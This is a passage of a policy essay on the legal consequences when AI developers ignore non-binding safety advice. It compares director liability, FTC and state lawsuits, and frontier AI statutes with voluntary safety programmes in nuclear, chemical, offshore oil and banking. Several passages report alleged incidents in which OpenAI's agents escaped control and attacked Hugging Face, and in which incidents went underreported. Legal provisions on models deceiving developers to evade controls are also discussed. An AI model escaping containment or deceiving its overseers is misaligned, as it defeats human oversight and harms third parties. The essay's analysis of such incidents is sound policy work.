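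A prosecutor would also have trouble using advice from the AI Security Institute. Section 8 defines health and safety guidance as material from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation, and the institute enforces none. Jurors could still consider the advice, because the act lets them consider anything else they think relevant. But the offence requires a death, and the act does not allow prosecutors to charge individual directors with helping to commit the offence.

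### The directors' duty to oversee

Directors face a different kind of claim in Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI have incorporated their main companies. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The Delaware courts developed this duty from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. To win, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, either by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they had.

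For two decades judges dismissed most of these cases early. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. A listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. Managers knew of earlier contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations, but the court said that routine compliance by managers didn't show that the board was overseeing safety.

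The Boeing case followed the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In September 2021 a Delaware judge found that shareholders had plausibly alleged both kinds of failure. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. After the first crash, the directors treated the accident largely as a public-relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, before any court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

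Directors can defend a decision not to follow non-binding guidance much more easily than a decision to break the law. Delaware judges do not let directors knowingly choose illegal conduct, however profitable it is, but they give directors wide freedom over business risks. In 2021 shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used its product to reach thousands of customers. They cited cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange. The judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because this guidance did not legally require particular security procedures. He thought the board had overseen the risk poorly, but he did not find bad faith.

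A board that hears METR's objections, discusses them and votes to go ahead is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if the decision turns out badly, while a board that never arranged to hear such objections is more exposed. The duty gives directors a reason to make sure advice reaches them, but little reason to follow it. Anthropic's directors might learn of an objection too late, because its Responsible Scaling Officer can approve some releases without informing the board.

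In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers also have oversight duties within their own areas, which could apply to the officer in charge of a developer's safety framework. In practice, enforcing these duties requires a shareholder willing to sue, and employees and early investors in a private company may be reluctant to do so. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reports that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. A listing would give the company many more shareholders who could sue.

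### Public promises as statements to consumers

Regulators can sometimes act before anyone is hurt by treating a company's safety promise as a claim about its product. To prove deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC must show that the company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a matter that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

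The FTC has used both powers over data security, and in one case non-binding guidance helped it. Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this defence, partly because the agency had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue. Although the guidebook was not binding, Wyndham could have learned from it what the agency might consider unfair.

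The FTC is investigating frontier AI developers. It opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC can use the marketing material to compare what the companies advertised with what their engineers knew.

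On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae reported that by early November the FTC had not announced legal action against either developer or a date for the testimony. A first case might not bring a fine, because the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a deceptive company and can seek penalties only if the company then breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken the order.

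California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

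Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. This claim doesn't depend on any promise. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge would have to weigh the harm against the value, and past advice about containing models could help show which precautions were practical.

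Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also cited the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards. The tugboat owners' experience suggests that pointing to other labs is a weak defense on the question of care. That defense may be stronger against the deception claim if OpenAI had warned the public about the same problem. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

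California is seeking court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties counted that way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

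Other states have sued over ChatGPT itself. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight attorneys general filed in their own state courts on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, accusing them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If Florida can prove that Altman received a particular warning and then publicly contradicted it, the warning becomes evidence of deception, even though he had no duty to follow it.

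An awkward side effect of deception law is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. A regulator can easily test a statement that a developer "will not release" a model without a certain safeguard, but it is much harder to prove that a promise to "take safety seriously" was false. Silence about safety is even harder to challenge, unless it misleads customers. The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord, whose public commitments may be easier to enforce as statements to consumers than as an agreement.

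### Statutes that make companies keep their own promises

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

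The law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework, but doesn't require it to adopt any of them. If NIST recommended repeating dangerous-capability tests after every major update, a developer could explain that it tests on a different schedule. But if it wrote that it followed NIST's recommendation and then skipped a test, the attorney general could enforce what it wrote.

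New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its final form it closely resembles California's law, but it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also generally gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Neither state requires an independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. Both penalize the company, so an executive who approved the breach wouldn't pay the penalty.

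Illinois enacted the third such law, SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that a developer could comply fully with the state laws on safety frameworks and still have an inadequate framework. ARI wants Congress to set minimum standards, to have the government check whether each developer meets them, and to require each company to name an officer responsible for its framework. Its proposal would also stop regulators from lowering the standards in a later review. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

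SB 53's requirement that developers report "critical safety incidents" is also limited, and OpenAI might reasonably have doubted whether it covered the attack on Hugging Face. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported that the attack caused either. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

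The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law lets him rely on breaches of other statutes. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

### The European code

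The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding under the EU's AI Act. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaking them.

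A developer may use the code to show that it meets these duties. One that doesn't sign must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. The code resembles the British approved codes of practice but is somewhat weaker for both companies and the regulator. Signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, whereas following a formal European standard would, and the Commission can't fine a company just for refusing to sign.

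Fines for breaking the act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the company made under the code. A signatory could ask for a smaller fine if it had kept most of its commitments, but would have a poor argument if it had ignored them.

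The code doesn't give people a right to damages if a model harms them. As Kierans and colleagues note, the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Many claimants would still have to rely on national negligence law.

### Fukushima and the official warning

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade considering what executives owed the public after a non-binding official warning. In July 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance at about 20 percent within 30 years. The assessment did not require power companies to act.

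Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. In 2008 its engineers used the assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. They took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, who decided in July to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before TEPCO built any defences. TEPCO had still not built them on 11 March 2011, when waves of up to 14 metres flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

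Prosecutors twice declined to charge the executives, but in 2015 a panel of citizens forced a trial for professional negligence causing death and injury, chiefly over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients after the evacuation. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* reports that Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, argued that the data were unreliable and that they had trusted the company's safety officials to take appropriate measures. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019 because it did not accept that they could have foreseen so large a tsunami. A higher court agreed in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

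The shareholders' case concerned the same warning, but the first court to rule found the assessment reliable enough to require a response. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO more than ¥13 trillion, then about $95 billion. It held that the executives could reasonably ask engineers for further study but should have acted in the meantime, because TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight.

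On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision and cancelled the award. *東日本大震災から15年*, a review of the 15 years since the disaster, explains that the judges found the executives could not have foreseen the giant tsunami. Both courts considered the same assessment, 15.7-metre estimate and decision to wait, but they disagreed about how certain a warning must be before directors have to spend money on it. AI developers can expect the same argument over tests that give only a rough probability of disaster.

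TEPCO itself has had to pay, because Japan's nuclear compensation law makes the operator liable without proof of negligence. Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* reports a judgment of 2 September 2026 that awarded 103 evacuees about ¥90 million in total. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO must pay again after a Sendai High Court ruling on 16 October in another Fukushima case.

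The government has escaped liability. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the disaster could have happened even if officials had ordered TEPCO to act. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reports that a judge in a later case said a sea wall built to the estimates of the time would not have prevented the flooding. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more evacuee cases, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

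Japanese directors can also protect themselves by consulting experts. In 2026 shareholders of another utility, Hokuriku Electric, tried to stop it from restarting two reactors. The judge said a decision to restart after experts had examined safety would not normally breach the directors' duty, according to Kyodo News' *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. That rule encourages directors to seek advice, but it may also encourage them to commission another study when they would rather not act on a warning they already have.

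### Does liability discourage written records?

Lawyers have reason to object to recording why a company declined advice. If a developer writes that it declined a tester's recommendation because it was too expensive, a future claimant can use that record as evidence. Prosecutors would have had a weaker case if TEPCO's engineers had never calculated the 15.7-metre figure. A developer's lawyers may therefore tell staff to discuss recommendations by telephone, or not to ask for advice at all. Outside evaluators may also write less frankly if they expect a subpoena, and Infobae notes that METR is among the organisations covered by the FTC's investigation.

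Aviation regulators faced the same problem with pilots, who won't report their own mistakes if doing so will lose them their licences. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. Congress also lets the FAA keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential, and bars claimants from using the NTSB's accident reports in suits for damages.

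These aviation protections don't reliably keep an airline's internal safety reports out of a civil trial. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave qualified protection to pilots' reports after a crash in Colombia, but a Kentucky court refused similar protection in 2008. The protections are much stronger for people who supply warnings, and they don't excuse a manager who reads a report and decides to ignore it.

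AI regulators could make the same distinction. An engineer who reports that a model escaped its test environment would be protected from punishment, and the regulator could keep the report confidential. Investigators and courts could still examine the executive's decision about what to do next. Some executives would still write defensively, but the company needs the engineer's report more than it needs a candid explanation from the executive.

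Missing records can hurt a company too. Blue Bell's directors were in legal trouble partly because their minutes did not mention food safety. California is using the gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and the 27 it disclosed as evidence of deception. A record that gives a sensible reason for declining advice can also be a defence, because negligence depends on whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. These opinions concerned nuclear companies, so they don't prove that documentation would reduce an AI developer's liability.

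A company's incentive to keep a record depends on what happens if it keeps none. If a court treats a missing record as neutral, a cautious lawyer will advise against keeping one. If the law requires an entry for each serious recommendation and lets the court draw an adverse inference when one is missing, the same lawyer will want the company to write the entry and give its best reasons.

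## Has non-binding safety guidance worked in other industries?

Courts usually become involved only after something has gone wrong. Several hazardous industries have tried to make companies take voluntary safety advice seriously before then, with very mixed results. The results seem to depend more on who checked whether companies had followed the advice, and what a company could lose by ignoring it, than on the quality of the advice.

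| Voluntary programme | Who checked | What a company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, US nuclear plants, from 1979 | Visiting teams, about every two years | Its standing among other chief executives, and cheaper insurance |
| Severe accident guidelines, the same plants, from the 1990s | No routine government inspection before 2011 | Very little |
| Responsible Care, US chemical companies, from 1988 | Mainly the companies themselves until the 2000s | In theory, its place in the trade association |
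| Offshore safety management, US oil and gas, 1993 to 2010 | Mainly the companies themselves | Very little |
| Model-risk guidance, US banks, from 2011 | Government examiners, who return regularly | The examiners' good opinion, though less so since April 2026 |

### Nuclear plants that grade each other

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Its standards for running a plant often go beyond what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires, but INPO has no legal power to enforce them.

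About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of around 20 people, some of them borrowed from other companies' plants. They spend roughly two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. The team then reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company has to explain how it will fix the problems the team found, and the next team checks whether it did.

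Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed its grades for nuclear plants to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who all knew its grade.

Those peers had reasons to care because another serious accident could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country. If an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers, federal law also requires all the operators to contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

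Even so, peer pressure was sometimes not enough without the regulator. Rees recounts how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without persuading its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to correct the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to Philadelphia Electric's directors condemning the company's management, and its chairman and president soon left. The directors had much more reason to listen to INPO after the shutdown because the plant was earning nothing.

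The government also relies on INPO's work. In 1985 the NRC let INPO accredit plants' training programmes instead of writing its own training rule. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had told the agency to make training requirements mandatory, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. Plants can still use INPO's accreditation to show that they meet the rule. According to the NRC, INPO wrote a section of the US national report on the response to Fukushima.

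American nuclear plants have run much better since INPO began. By the industry's own figures, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and usually not at all in 2009. Reactors shut down automatically when conditions leave their safe range, so fewer shutdowns suggest better operation and maintenance. Workers' combined radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

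It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also stationed inspectors at every plant and ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many plants passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets and lost money whenever a reactor was idle. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at those plants did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. Every American operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare them with.

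INPO's visits did not catch everything either. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors were visiting the plant.

Operators in other countries adopted INPO's peer reviews but not all of the pressure behind them. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member. Before 2011 the association's reviews were less frequent than INPO's and dealt mainly with daily operations, so a good review was little evidence that the plant could survive a tsunami. INPO's teams might have missed the tsunami risk too, since they also concentrated on how a plant was run rather than where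 it was built.

INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, which probably makes plant staff franker with its evaluators. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. Executives answer to their peers, their insurer and, to some extent, the regulator, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

### Guidelines that plants adopted and then neglected

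US nuclear plants also provide a good test of guidance with much weaker backing. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that before Three Mile Island, emergency procedures required workers to diagnose an accident's cause before they could work out what to do. The procedures also helped little when the equipment they called for was broken. After the accident, the industry improved them and later wrote severe accident management guidelines for the worst situation, in which the reactor core has already been damaged and workers are trying to limit the release of radiation.

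The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015) reports that the nuclear industry began a voluntary programme in 1990 and that the NRC accepted the approach in 1994. The NRC reviewed the plants' progress in 1997 and 1998 and concluded that the programme had met its overall objectives. It then left the guidelines out of its routine inspections.

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the NRC had its resident inspectors review the guidelines for all 104 operating US reactors. It published the results in June.

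| What inspectors found in 2011 | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Had put the guidelines in place | 100% |
| Kept them in the technical support centre, generally the best location | 97% |
| Had given staff initial training | 92% |
| Kept them in the control room | 89% |
| Kept them in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Periodically used them in emergency drills | 61% |
| Included them in regular reviews and revisions | 42% |

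Plants had mostly completed the one-time tasks, such as writing the guidelines and training staff, but did much worse at the tasks they had to repeat. An agency that looked only at the first few rows could have declared the programme a success, as the NRC more or less did in 1998.

The NRC's *Summary of Observations* describes inconsistent implementation but states that none of the individual observations posed a significant safety issue. Staff generally seemed to know the guidelines. The agency's post-Fukushima task force also said the inspections did not show that the guidelines would have failed in an accident. But the NRC attributed the inconsistency to the programme's voluntary nature. INPO was visiting and grading the same plants every two years, and the threat of a poor grade evidently did not make all of them practise for a core meltdown.

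The task force recommended in July 2011 that the NRC require the guidelines, and the agency's staff put that requirement in a draft rule in 2015. The commissioners took it out. Chairman Stephen Burns argued that plants had corrected the problems found in 2011 and that the industry had updated its guidance. He also cited the industry's offer to have every site commit formally in writing to maintaining the guidelines. The staff's own risk estimates showed only a small safety benefit, so they had relied on the unquantified value of an extra layer of defence. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki objected that this argument could justify any safety requirement.

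Edwin Lyman, a scientist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, replied that emergency plans are worthless unless plants maintain and practise them. He accused the NRC of "allowing the industry to regulate itself". That was slightly unfair to Burns, who wanted inspectors to check periodically that plants followed the voluntary guidelines. His compromise addressed the lack of government checks after 1998, but it left inspectors with less power to act on what they found, because a plant that let its drills lapse would not be breaking an NRC rule.

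The agency was stricter about other lessons from Fukushima. On 12 March 2012, a year after the earthquake, it ordered every plant to be able to cool its reactor and used fuel indefinitely without its permanent electricity supply. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned that order and another on monitoring the water level around used fuel into a general rule. The NRC estimated that the rule would add only about $110,000 in costs per site, since plants had already done most of the work under the orders.

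### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours, and they largely assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but apparently expelled none during the programme's first decade.

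Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the US programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic chemical releases between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of the same size and industry.

King and Lenox found that the companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties, because a company can join for the reputation and leave other members to make the improvements.

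This study is not conclusive, because companies chose whether to join the programme. If heavy polluters joined because they expected trouble with regulators, that trouble could explain their later performance. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have directly affected its pollution. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

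*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. This estimate and the one for pollution both depend on whether their correction for self-selection works. If it does, the same voluntary codes failed to reduce pollution but helped to prevent accidents. One plausible explanation is that a company has more reason to follow voluntary advice when it would suffer the harm itself. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the plant.

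In the early 2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, but the pollution studies end too early to measure the effect. Research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that has used outside certification since 1996, suggests that outside certification may help. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that certified American facilities reduced their toxic emissions more than similar uncertified ones. But ISO 14001 also has a self-selection problem, because companies that are already improving will find certification easier.

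### Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

The US government left safety management in the offshore oil industry voluntary for 17 years. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, published a recommended practice for managing safety and environmental risks on offshore platforms. Its topics included hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance, training and audits. The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, encouraged companies to use it but did not require them to.

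By June 2009 the agency had decided that encouragement was not enough and proposed to make four parts of the practice mandatory: analysing hazards, controlling changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment in working order. Companies objected, and BP wrote in a letter that September that industry statistics showed the voluntary programmes were very successful. Seven months later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

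BP's statistics may have been accurate, but they could not support the conclusion BP wanted to draw. Offshore companies mostly counted injuries and small spills, which happen often enough to produce a trend. A run of years with few injuries is weak evidence about the chance of a blowout.

In October 2010 the government wrote the whole recommended practice into a federal rule and gave companies a year to comply. Amendments in 2013 required independent auditors and gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work. Making the practice compulsory left the industry's text almost unchanged, but gave the regulator the power to demand a company's audit and penalise it for not having a programme.

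One disaster cannot prove that the voluntary approach failed or that the rule would have saved the rig. BP already had a company-wide safety management system. The presidential commission that investigated the explosion traced most of the mistakes to management failures, which can also happen at a company with complete paperwork. The commission recommended that the industry create a body like INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute because the institute lobbies for the industry. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of the institute.

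### Bank examiners who come back

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much they might lose on an investment. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on testing and controlling these models. The guidance did not have the force of law, but examiners visit most banks every 12 to 18 months and watch the largest ones continuously. An examiner who thought a bank tested its models badly could raise the problem with its managers and ask about it again on the next visit. Banks came to rely heavily on the guidance, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick.

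The guidance did not prevent a major failure at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, the bank introduced a new risk model for part of its trading. The model understated the risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error, and the bank lost more than $6 billion on that trading that year. In January 2013 the OCC issued a binding order against the bank that cited inadequate control of its models, among other failings. Banks had reason to take an examiner's advice about models seriously because such an order could follow.

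Regulators have since weakened this arrangement. On 17 April 2026 they withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) likewise explains that departing from the guidance will not by itself bring criticism. However, a footnote in the guidance allows regulators to act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

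Suppose an examiner finds that only the team that built a lending model has checked it. Under the new guidance, she can't criticise the bank just because the regulators advise independent review. She has to connect the weak check to an unsafe practice, which is harder to do before the model has caused losses. Examiners still return, so a cautious bank will probably keep much of its old system. But a bank that wants to save money now has a better argument for declining the advice.

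The content of the advice has changed less. Regulators still recommend "effective challenge", in which experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank criticise a model and get it changed. They also suggest that banks keep documents to track recommendations, their responses and any exceptions, much as an airline would record its decisions about a safety alert. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on those models.

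This is useful evidence about how examiners can influence a bank without a binding rule, but it does not show that banks with better model controls lost less money.

### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Much of the advice in these industries is for companies to manage safety systematically, so it matters whether this prevents accidents. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) commissioned a review after Australia began requiring safety management systems in air, sea and rail transport. For that review, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, Thomas (2012) searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, but only 37 met his criteria, which included publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a numerical measure of safety.

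Of those 37 studies, 23 concerned ordinary workplace injuries and 14 concerned rare catastrophes. Only three came from aviation and none from railways. Thomas also separated the studies by how they measured safety:

| Measure of safety | Workplace injuries | Rare catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, such as accident rates or observed behaviour | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Workers' or managers' own reports | 8 | 10 | 18 |
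| Total | 23 | 14 | 37 |

The results for workplace injuries were fairly encouraging. Most of the 15 objective studies found that at least some parts of a safety management system were associated with better results. In two of them, manufacturing and chemical companies with certified systems had significantly lower accident rates. But researchers disagreed about which parts mattered. Accident investigation and safety incentives stood out in Thai construction, for example, while American manufacturers benefited most from identifying hazards and tracking the fixes.

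The four objective studies of catastrophes gave much less support. At hazardous plants in Europe, scores from a standard safety audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks. An American study found only weak evidence that a company's everyday injury rate predicted major accidents, the same problem BP's statistics had. In the British offshore industry, however, researchers linked lower accident rates to management commitment and programmes for monitoring and improving workers' health.

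The research was mostly poor. Thomas graded each study on a scale that Australian medical researchers use for studies of treatments. He found one earlier systematic review and one randomised trial. The trial covered 15 manufacturing sites but did not measure whether safety improved. Another 16 studies received the lowest grade. Many asked the same people how good their safety system was and how safe their workplace was, so a manager could create a link between the two just by rating both generously.

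The review is not entirely consistent about whether safety management systems work. Thomas writes in the opening summary that they appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but later writes that even the most recent research could not adequately answer whether they are effective. The later statement fits the evidence on catastrophes better, and the earlier one is reasonable only for workplace injuries.

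Better studies are hard to do because fatal accidents are rare. Suppose one large group of airlines has a fatal accident every year on average, and an otherwise identical group with safety management systems has one every two years. Even with an improvement that large, researchers would need about 45 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from luck at the usual standard of statistical significance. Over that time, new aircraft and better training would also change both groups.

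Thomas points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. A company doesn't need a trial to know that preventing a repeat of an accident requires finding out what caused it. This argument works well for accident investigation but less well for the many other activities that companies now include in these systems. Thomas warns that each addition may take time and money away from the parts that matter most.

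The ATSB's later *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* reports that several recent investigations found significant problems in how airlines had set up and used their systems. The bureau is now studying the most common weaknesses. This will help airlines improve the systems they already have, but it won't show how many accidents such systems prevent.

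### Lessons for AI consortia

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from voluntary safety work in aviation and four from nuclear power, then make five recommendations to AI industry consortia and two to national regulators. They mainly argue that consortia can apply AI companies' own expertise and resources to new risks without overburdening those companies. They had particularly in mind the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and a consortium of more than 200 organisations that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced in February 2024.

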